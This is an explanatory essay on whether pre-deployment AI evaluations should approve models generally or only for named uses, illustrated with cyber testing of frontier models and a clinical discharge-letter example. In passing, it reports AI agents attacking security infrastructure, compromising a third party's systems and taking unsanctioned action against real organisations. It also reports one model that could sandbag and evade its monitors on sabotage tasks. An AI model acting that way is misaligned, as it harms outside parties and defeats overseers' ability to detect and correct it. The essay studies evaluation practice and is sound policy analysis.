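# Should pre-deployment AI evaluations certify models in general or only for specified conditions of use?

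## What can a test before release certify?

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its developer releases it or puts it to use. Developers test their own models, and public bodies also test some of them. These bodies include the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that remained unreleased.

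A company releases a model partly because it did well in tests, and a customer may buy it for the same reason. People disagree about what a good result justifies. One view is that it can justify general approval, meaning the model may be released without limits on who uses it or for what. Another is that it justifies only conditional approval, which is limited to stated users, purposes, settings and safeguards. The choice between these views depends a good deal on what testers examine and what their scores measure.

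### One model, several systems

Strictly speaking, a model is a trained network, defined by its weights (the numbers that training produces). People almost always use a model as part of a system, which also includes instructions, tools, filters, monitoring and an interface. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, makes a similar distinction and counts standing prompts and searchable databases as parts of the system.

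The developer of an invented model, Heron 2, offers it in three ways. The first is a chatbot on a web page. The developer's instructions precede every conversation, a filter screens questions and answers, and a person reads each reply before acting on it. The second is a coding agent, which gives the same model a terminal, a folder of files and several hours to work, so a bad output can delete a database. Both are forms of hosted access, meaning that the model runs on servers the developer or a contracted provider controls. Third, the developer publishes the weights as a file that anyone can download, run and alter, which makes Heron 2 an open-weight model too. The file comes without the filter, and without the monitoring unless the new owner rebuilds it. Someone who tests the chatbot thoroughly learns a lot about the chatbot, less about the coding agent, and very little about what strangers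 will do with the file.

AI developers already release one model as several systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as "two configurations" of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which covers the November update, explains that the company can offer the model to everyone because of Fable's safeguards. Both configurations use the same underlying model, so the justification for the wider release must depend on the system as a whole.

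Even small differences between systems can matter. OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for unauthorised actions, and the monitor sometimes pauses a task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a user of ChatGPT or of Codex, the company's coding agent, may then be able to review the action and continue. On the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, the task stops.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what holds it back

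A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to bring out its best performance by giving it tools, refining the prompts and sometimes training it further. OpenAI evaluated Astra this way before the September 2026 release. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous abilities, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

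Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material during training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold.

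A test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability but, as Grey and Segerie stress, it cannot prove that the ability is absent. Failing to elicit the ability only makes its absence more likely, because the testers may have written poor prompts or the model may have underperformed strategically, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

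A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do by default when it has several options. OpenAI built one after an incident in which agents working on a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of a third party, the AI company Hugging Face. Testers gave models the hardest tasks from that evaluation, where they could take a shortcut by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. In a second experiment, an automatic reviewer refused one of the model's commands, and testers watched whether the model would stop, look for a safer route, or try to get around the reviewer. Astra did not try to get around it.

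These results are encouraging, but they are about particular simulated settings, and OpenAI cautions that the shortcut figures describe test conditions without cyber safeguards, not normal use. Tendencies also appear when nobody is testing for them. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, under deliberately permissive conditions with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Tendency is also hard to separate from ability. Grey and Segerie point out that a model's truthfulness score can rise because it has become more honest, or merely because it knows more.

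A safeguard evaluation tests how well protections hold when a user or the model itself tries to get past them. OpenAI prepared for both. For users, it ran a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. The share of attackers who would succeed against Astra could be higher than the remaining 8.5%, because an attacker can send many requests and keep the one that works, or lower, because automatic classifiers and offline detection back up the refusals.

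Grey and Segerie use the term "control evaluation" for tests in which the model is the adversary. On these, Astra did worse than its predecessor in one respect. It had more control over its written reasoning, was less likely to put incriminating information there, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI had told it to try to evade them. Still, the company was releasing a model that broke the rules less often in its tests but was harder to catch if it did, and a single grade cannot express both results.

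All such tests measure actual harm only indirectly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs from evaluations of what people manage to do with them. Uplift studies are of the second kind, comparing how people carry out a task with and without the model. CSET cites a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest on planning biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did. The models tested are long out of date, but the difficulty the study exposed remains, because how dangerous an answer is depends partly on who is reading it.

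### Testing with safeguards off, and on

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in none. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment.

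A test with the safeguards off shows what capabilities an attacker would have if the safeguards failed or the model's weights leaked. The result therefore matters even though the public product has safeguards, but it doesn't show that any subscriber can now break into a well-defended company. A test with the safeguards on is also needed to show what a user can get from the product as it stands, and neither test can replace the other.

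In a small example in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models that are now well behind the frontier. They first tested each model on potentially dangerous chemistry, using questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70 to 75% right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of these requests, and the other three models each complied with fewer than 15%.

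o1 scored about the same as GPT-4o on the knowledge test and about the same as Gemini, which knew far less, on the refusal test. Combining the two results let Bowen and colleagues reach more useful verdicts: o1 seemed safe to offer through a controlled API so long as OpenAI kept the weights secure, Claude and Gemini might be safe even with broader access, and GPT-4o needed stronger protections. They acknowledged that their cut-offs (60% for knowledge, 20% for compliance) were arbitrary, and that the mild questions were a stand-in for models without safeguards, which they could not obtain. Their reasoning holds despite these weaknesses. Their verdict on o1 is a conditional approval, since it covers one way of supplying the model and would no longer apply if the weights leaked.

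In 2025 the same researchers complained that most companies reported only one of the two kinds of result. Practice has since improved somewhat. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI published both kinds of result for Astra, though a careless reader could still confuse them because its figures for the fresh set of flaws reflect Daybreak Blue, a programme of wider access for defensive work, not the default product.

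### An approval in five parts

A test result becomes an approval when someone attaches a claim to it. To be checkable, the claim must state the object tested, the property claimed, the conditions, the evidence, and the changes that would invalidate it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist for describing the object and conditions of a test in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. They want evaluators to state the subject's "identity conditions", such as its name, its version and whether it is a fine-tuned variant (one trained further from the original). They also want the "operational context", which covers how testers accessed the model, the settings and tools they used, and their computing budget. Their checklist is for evaluations, but an approval also covers future use, so it needs an expiry clause. That clause may be triggered even if the model hasn't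 changed. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Suppose the developer of Heron 2 starts with the chatbot and the coding agent, and publishes the weights some months later. Here are two approvals in this form, covering only the risk of cyberattacks, as they might read while the weights are still only on the developer's servers.

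| | General approval | Conditional approval |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The weights of Heron 2, version 2.0 | Heron 2, version 2.0, inside the developer's coding agent, with its present instructions, tools, filter and monitor |
| Property claimed | Nobody can get serious help with a cyberattack from the model, however they run or alter it | Customers cannot get serious help with a cyberattack from the agent, and the agent keeps to its task |
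| Conditions | None | Businesses whose identity the developer has checked; ordinary software work; hosted access only; filter and monitor switched on |
| Evidence | Capability tests with every safeguard off, some of them after hostile retraining, all below the danger threshold | Outside testers' attempts to beat the filter; propensity tests with the agent's real tools; capability tests with safeguards off, to show the stakes if the filter fails |
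| Changes that end it | Any new technique, tool or computing budget that lifts the model over the threshold | A new version of the model, filter or tools; a jailbreak that works; a new class of customer; a copy of the weights leaving the developer's servers |

The general approval sets no conditions, so it needs more evidence, because its claim has to hold in every system that anyone might build around the weights. If Heron 2 scores above the threshold, the general approval fails, but the conditional one may still hold because of the filter. The conditional approval lapses as soon as the developer publishes the weights, while the general one still holds if it was correct in the first place.

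### Who certifies anything today?

Few current evaluations produce anything like the results in either column. Most produce a report, or a company decision with a report attached. OpenAI released Astra because it believed its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm far enough under its own framework. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It said it held this judgment "with some uncertainty", and released the model in its two configurations.

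The public bodies do not approve releases either. AISI says its role is to evaluate and understand models and reveal risks before they reach the public. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements with developers are for sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements. Some law does address testing, and Carro and colleagues note that benchmarks have a role in the European Union's AI Act.

"Certify" is thus a strong word for what happens now. Here it means making any finding on which a release relies, whether by a company, an institute or a regulator. Should such a finding cover the model whatever its use, or only the uses it names? If it covers only named uses, can anyone enforce its conditions once someone else has the model?

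## What is the case for judging the model whatever its use?

A general-purpose model such as Heron 2 has no fixed purpose, so its developer can't list all the conditions in which it has to work. A company that makes brakes, by contrast, can list the speeds and temperatures at which they have to work, and test them there. The same model weights might draft a lease or repair a hospital's booking software, and the developer will learn of many uses only after customers have found them.

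Such a list is even less helpful against malicious users, because they choose the setting themselves. A condition such as "ordinary software work" restrains only people who already intend to respect it. Someone who wants to rob a bank will ignore it and pick whatever tools, prompts and number of attempts suit the robbery. If testers looked only at ordinary software work, they would learn least about malicious users, who are their main concern.

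The argument also depends on some capabilities being dangerous in many settings, which is plausible for a few of them. If a model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and turn it into a working attack, a criminal can profit from that through a chatbot, a coding agent or a downloaded file, though some are more convenient than others. It is much less plausible for everyday failures, such as an invented drug dose, which can kill a patient in a clinic but does no harm in a novel. So the argument covers a short list of severe harms and does not help an employer who wants to know whether Heron 2 screens job applicants fairly.

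For the harms on that list, testers should find the highest level of dangerous ability that the model can reach in any possible system and compare it with a threshold. If that maximum is below the threshold, the model is below the threshold in every system. Nobody then has to test the chatbot, the agent and the file separately, or trust users to keep to any conditions, and the result would still hold if the weights were stolen. The logic is sound, but it requires the maximum over all possible systems, including those that nobody has built yet, and testers can try only a few.

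### From a test result to a safeguard

Several large developers have built this reasoning into safety frameworks, which are written policies for deciding when a model needs protection. OpenAI recently had to apply the top level of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which it tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it offers a plausible route to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, without advanced AI. Testers must also be able to measure the capability. Some dangers that fail one of these criteria go on a separate research list.

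Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. This definition applies whoever the customer is and whatever the product is for. If a model is High, OpenAI must have strong security controls. It must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before it uses the model on a large scale in-house. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release needs, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice.

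Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that its preliminary results were too strong to rule that level out. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September. At first, only a small group of testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work.

Whether OpenAI followed its framework to the letter is debatable. The 2025 text calls for a halt in development, but OpenAI describes pausing certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then resuming smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said it was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, so a developer that sets its own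 threshold can also change the consequences of crossing it.

A threshold also has to be clear enough for someone to compare a score with it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, complains that the High threshold for biology and chemistry leaves unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them. It also calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and objects to the word "automating", since a model might make human hackers far more effective well before it could replace them. Both complaints seem fair. Two competent teams could run the same tests on Heron 2, get the same scores and still disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

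Even so, the framework shows how general approval can work for weak models and why it stops working for stronger ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. That is close to general approval with respect to those risks, because it relies on what the models could not do. In February 2026 the company deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and by September Astra was Critical. Above a threshold, OpenAI assesses how likely severe harm is given its safeguards. It tests the model's abilities without reference to any particular use, but it can approve the model only together with its safeguards, so the approval is conditional.

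### A hardened network and an easy start

AISI's test on Zero Energy is the clearest recent case of testers looking for an upper limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the simulated network. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has separate corporate, management and research areas. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI gave it no guidance beyond the goal of gaining administrative control of the research area.

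| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". AISI had reported only in April that a model had, for the first time, completed its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

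These results support the case for judging the model. Both Astras are general-purpose models, and both worked without human guidance. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results fit the second half of that threshold well, since the models had only a high-level goal and had to devise an attack on a hardened target. They are less direct evidence for the first half, which requires a model to find and exploit flaws in many real systems.

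But the disabled safeguards were only one of many conditions on these results, Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network had automated protection on its machines but no active defenders, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was small and had no real users, no cloud services, and none of the old equipment found in most companies. A mistake in a router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first getting through the outer machines.

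Most of these conditions probably made the test easier than a real attack. But other features of the test may have led AISI to underestimate the models. It said that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The claim that "Astra can break into a hardened network" therefore leaves out important test conditions. With their cyber safeguards off, two models took over a small, self-contained network that nobody was actively defending, and a router error gave them a better starting point than the testers had planned. The result is still alarming, and the router error is not a good reason to think a model harmless when it can spend 15 hours inventing ways through a company's defences. But even a capability test meant to apply to every use takes place in one set-up,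 and anyone who relies on the result needs to know which features of that set-up mattered. AISI's description makes that possible, though only a repeat with the router fixed and defenders on duty would show how much those two features affected the result.

### Can safety belong to the model?

If dangerous abilities can belong to a model, perhaps safety can too. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argued that some protections belong in the model itself and others in the system or the context of deployment. He thought that choosing where to put them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either level are unhelpful. He was replying to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which compares making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

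O'Keefe makes a modest claim about where developers should intervene. Whether it also supports general approval depends on the kind of intervention. Suppose the developer of Heron 2 leaves all material on making nerve agents out of the training data, and the model never learns to make them. The chatbot, the coding agent and the published file would all lack that knowledge, at least until somebody restored it through further training or gave the model a searchable library that contained it. In this case the model is safe in this respect whatever its use, so testing the model is the right way to check.

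Refusals are a harder case because some of them depend on more than the model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests, and that training is in the weights, so it applies wherever OpenAI offers the model. But OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and this stricter behavior depends on OpenAI's account system to flag them. If someone copied the weights to a private computer, no such system would be there. A test of the model could show that it becomes stricter when it receives a flag, but not whether it would ever receive one.

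O'Keefe is right that some protections belong in the model. Astra's refusals are a good example, since OpenAI reports a large improvement over its predecessor. His argument supports testing the model as well as the system around it. It doesn't justify releasing a capable model without conditions, because a trained refusal leaves the underlying ability in place, and anyone with the weights can try to train the refusal away. General approval is easier to justify when the model lacks the ability altogether, because then nobody can use it for that purpose, whatever their intentions. But testers would still need a way to know that the ability is missing.

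### What testers can miss

Evaluators might stop a test too early. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The model was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected a higher limit to produce better results. The choice of limit can determine the outcome. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, the limit for some older models on its earlier simulations, it would very likely have recorded no successes, and Zero Energy would have looked secure.

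A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network before reaching the rest. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of the same model, which completed both Cooling Tower and the simulated attack on the weakly defended company. A certificate based on the first version's failure would have been falsely reassuring about the later one, even though both had the same name.

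New tools can make a model more capable without any change to its weights. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap piece of software wrapped around the models then closed the gap. Someone who had read only the first results might have approved the other 17 models because they seemed unable to complete the attack. Testers should use the best tools available, as defenders of model-level testing can reply, but a better tool may appear a month after the approval, and people will still be able to use it with an open-weight model.

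Testers may also measure something other than the capability they name. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a benchmark score is evidence from which people infer an ability, and that the inference depends on assumptions that evaluators seldom state. Most evaluations implicitly use classical test theory, which comes from the testing of humans. It treats a score as true ability plus random error, and the error averages out over repeated tests. Jo and Wilson argue that a more realistic formula for an AI model would look like this:

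φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

Here φ is the model's score on a question and θ is its ability on that question. The term s(x) is the effect of how the tester phrased the question, r(h) is the effect of settings such as how much randomness the model uses, and g(c) is the effect of context, such as standing instructions. The dots stand for other such influences, and ε is random error. Repeating the test averages out ε but not the other effects. A tester who always uses the same wording, settings and instructions could run Heron 2 ten thousand times and get a very precise estimate of θ combined with those effects, not of θ itself.

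Jo and Wilson also describe models of ability in which a task requires several skills and the test-taker must have all of them to succeed. Leaving aside slips and lucky guesses, a success shows that every skill is present, but a failure shows only that at least one is missing. Simulated attacks seem to be like this, which would explain why AISI was right to be careful about Cooling Tower. The model may have had the industrial skills all along and lacked something more mundane. If a user or a new tool supplied the missing piece, the model would immediately be able to carry out the whole attack.

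Finally, a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if its inputs look like a test. OpenAI's framework advises testers to overcome this if they can, and otherwise to make a cautious estimate of the most the model could do.

### Danger is easier to show than safety

Grey and Segerie's point that a test can prove an ability but not its absence also follows from the notation used earlier. Testers can show that a model is dangerous by finding one system s in which C(s) reaches T, but to show that it is safe whatever its use, they would have to establish that no such system exists. Failed attempts are weak evidence of that, especially when there are few of them. For example, if Heron 2 had a 10% chance of success per run against a simulated network, and the runs were independent, it would still fail all 12 of its runs more than a quarter of the time. An attacker who ran it 20 times would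 have an 88% chance of getting in at least once, and those 20 runs would total less than $3,500 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

A finding of danger is also more useful to people outside the laboratory. Once AISI has watched Astra take over Zero Energy, a security manager doesn't need to wait for a test on a copy of her network before improving its defences. She still can't assume that Astra would succeed against her network, since she may have a night shift watching for intruders and a correctly configured router. The model's ability to work out an attack on a well-protected network carries over to other networks, but its success rate may not.

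A high score is not always proof of danger either, as OpenAI recognised when it doubted Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench. But a false alarm is usually easier to correct than a missed ability, because people can repeat the test and look for the error. When testers have missed an ability, they have no successful result to examine.

The results for GPT-6 Astra show that a model's failure on a test can be misleading. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 39% on the challenges that Irregular classed as Hard, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any of the Elite challenges. In December AISI reported that the same Astra had broken into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. The two tests are quite different, so these results do not contradict each other. But it would have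 been a serious mistake to treat the zero on Elite challenges as a limit on what Astra could do to a well-defended target.

When testers can show neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe, someone has to decide which of the two needs proof. OpenAI required proof of safety in August, when it strengthened Astra's safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. That seems right for harms on this scale. If OpenAI had waited for proof of danger, it would have developed the model for several more weeks under weaker protections, and it later found that Astra was over the threshold.

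Proving that a model is safe is a much bigger task. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says a safety case should ideally come before any large training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company treats safety cases as an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. A safety case for general approval would be even harder to write because of the range of systems it would have to cover.

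A general judgment is easier to make when the model is far below the threshold. If Heron 2 can barely write a working program, its developer can be confident that better prompts and tools won't turn it into a serious attacker, and can reasonably say so without naming any users or purposes. The margin has to be larger than any capability other people could add after the tests. Booz Allen's ranking suggests that they can add a lot, since a cheap piece of software made the difference between the one model that finished and the 17 that did not.

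## What is the case for approving only specified uses?

Once a model is too capable to call harmless, its safety depends a good deal on who uses it and for what. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningless unless they specify a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee to open an attachment because a deadline is close. The text could be any work email, and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A developer that wanted its model to refuse every request for a phishing email would have to make it refuse to write emails in general, and would lose its customers in marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of an attacker's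 questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help him would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. In both cases a harmful task breaks down into harmless requests, and a tester who reads the answers one at a time will find nothing wrong.

They make exceptions for content that is bad however it is used, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that the model has memorised. They originally included intimate images of people who had not consented, but dropped that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone consented. They still think that refusing to make any nude images is a reasonable trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails. Cullen O'Keefe's reply that some protections do belong in the model is consistent with these exceptions.

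Narayanan and Kapoor's essay plays down what a model could add to a biological attack, because the information was already on the internet and the hard part was the laboratory work. That part is now out of date, since Anthropic has judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people make known weapons. But Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed for such a change. They wanted red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results out of a model, to give early warning of what attackers could soon do, such as automating a complex cyberattack. Red teaming of this kind tests capability, but they object to treating a good result as proof that nobody can misuse the model.

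Their argument doesn't fully support conditional approval. A model can't distinguish a phisher from a marketer, and approving it only for marketing won't help, because a phisher can claim to be a marketer. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and blacklists of web addresses. They also point out that a company hosting a model can review hundreds of an account's queries together, which is much easier than judging each one as it comes in. Conditions therefore restrain malicious users only if someone who can see the context enforces them. They do more to prevent accidental harm by honest users.

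### Limits borrowed from automated driving

Engineers who work on automated vehicles already state such conditions by declaring an operational design domain, the limits within which the vehicle should work properly, such as the type of road, the speed and the weather. Evidence that a car drives safely on a motorway on a clear day does not show that it is safe in a city or in snow.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety, because it concerns a system in the setting where people use it. They contrast it with "upstream" work on frontier models, which examines dangers that go beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

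*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the operational design domain to general-purpose models. Anyone deploying such a model in several fields would have to assess its risks separately for each intended use. She argues that the same hazard can have different causes and consequences in different fields.

Khlaaf's assessors would describe the use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could come, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data and money. They would then go through the combinations and record each hazard, its trigger and its possible effect. In one of her sample entries, the hazard is a skin cancer classifier whose training data represents some groups poorly. The trigger is its use on a patient who isn't white, and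 the possible effect is a missed cancer. Assessors would rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add protections, and rate it again until they had removed every undesirable risk. Khlaaf concedes that estimating likelihood is an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

One objection is that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. Khlaaf thinks it unproductive to assume that evaluators must deal with every conceivable task before they can approve any. She points to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles. She seems right on this point. A short list of approved uses is a failure only if every use needs approval on the first day, and a use missing from the list is one that nobody has tested yet.

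The most common uses are also predictable. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI's data for January 2026 showed that more than 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health questions. Developers of popular chatbots therefore cannot claim that they did not foresee medical use.

The objection is stronger for an open-ended chatbot. Someone may ask about a recipe and then, in the same conversation, about a pain in her chest. An approval for named uses would have to exclude the second question or else cover whatever people type, which would make it a general approval. Excluding the question could also harm users who have no doctor to ask. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. Listing uses therefore suits products built for a particular purpose. For an open-ended chatbot, a developer can test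 the few uses that are both common and risky, and acknowledge that it hasn't tested the rest.

### A discharge letter that a doctor checks

Suppose a hospital wants Heron 2 to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The approval might set these limits:

| | Within the approval | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drafting a letter from the patient's record | Choosing a treatment; answering patients' questions |
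| Patients | Adults leaving the general medical wards | Children; patients whose notes are in another language |
| User | A doctor who treated the patient, compares the draft with the record and signs it | A clerk; a doctor who signs without opening the record |
| System | Heron 2, version 2.0, on a contracted server, with the hospital's template | A new version; an added tool that suggests doses |

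The assessors then look for hazards. For example, a ward doctor might stop a patient's blood thinner but mention it only in a free-text note. If Heron 2 misses the note and lists the drug as current, the family doctor could keep prescribing it and the patient could have a serious bleed. Software that highlights differences between the letter and the pharmacy's records could catch the mistake, and so could the doctor who checks the letter. To find out how well these protections work, testers could have Heron 2 draft letters for 500 past patients and count the dangerous mistakes before and after doctors check the letters.

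The second count is essential because "a doctor checks" can describe very different roles. Khlaaf complains that companies use a "human in the loop" to shift accountability without saying what the human should do. The roles she lists range from correcting errors to being a "warm body". Approvers should specify which role the doctor has, and testers should measure whether doctors perform it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of diagnostic questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. When the model cited a source that supported its advice, physicians became more willing to accept correct advice, but their resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. Letters are not diagnostic questions, but suppose the same rates applied and Heron 2 made a serious mistake in 20 of the 500 drafts.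 Doctors who resisted 92% of mistakes would let one or two through, while doctors who resisted 35% would let through 13. A hospital that added source links to its drafts as a safety feature might therefore make its doctors less likely to catch mistakes.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model used in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet it made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice, wholly or partly, in 59% of those cases, or about 46 in every 1,000 encounters. Follow-up found that no patient came to harm as a result, but the clinicians were a much weaker safeguard than the phrase "a clinician reviews the advice" would suggest.

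Users may also drift away from the declared purpose. After six months, a tired doctor might start signing drafts unread, and a colleague might discover that the letter tool will also recommend an antibiotic if she asks it to. Both doctors have then left the approved conditions, even though the software hasn't changed. The hospital can make the colleague's shortcut difficult by building a tool that takes a patient's record and returns a letter, with no box for questions. Unread drafts are harder to prevent. The hospital could plant errors in letters for fictional patients and suspend the approval if its doctors catch too few. These safeguards cost money, and a hospital that won't pay for them shouldn't rely on an approval that depends on them.

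### Why narrow tests are easier to trust

Approving only named uses is attractive partly because testers know what to test. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why evaluation works better for systems built to do one job. For example, a developer might build a system to predict which patients will return to hospital within a month. The developer trains it on data from past patients and sets aside data from others whose outcomes are known. Testers then compare the system's predictions for this second group with what happened to them.

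Such a test is targeted, because it measures the thing the system is for. It is well-scoped, because testers know what kind of patient record the system will receive and can test the full range. It is reproducible, because another team using the same records and the same measure should get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single job, so testers fall back on broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the connection between those abilities and real tasks "often quite tenuous".

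Naming a use for Heron 2 brings back some of these advantages. Testers can focus on discharge letters and use the hospital's own records to set the scope. Reproducibility is harder to achieve because a letter has no single correct version and two doctors may disagree about whether an omission matters. Heron 2 also remains a general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues point out that even further training for one task doesn't turn such a model into a task-specific system. Heron 2 still has other abilities that a test on letters won't find.

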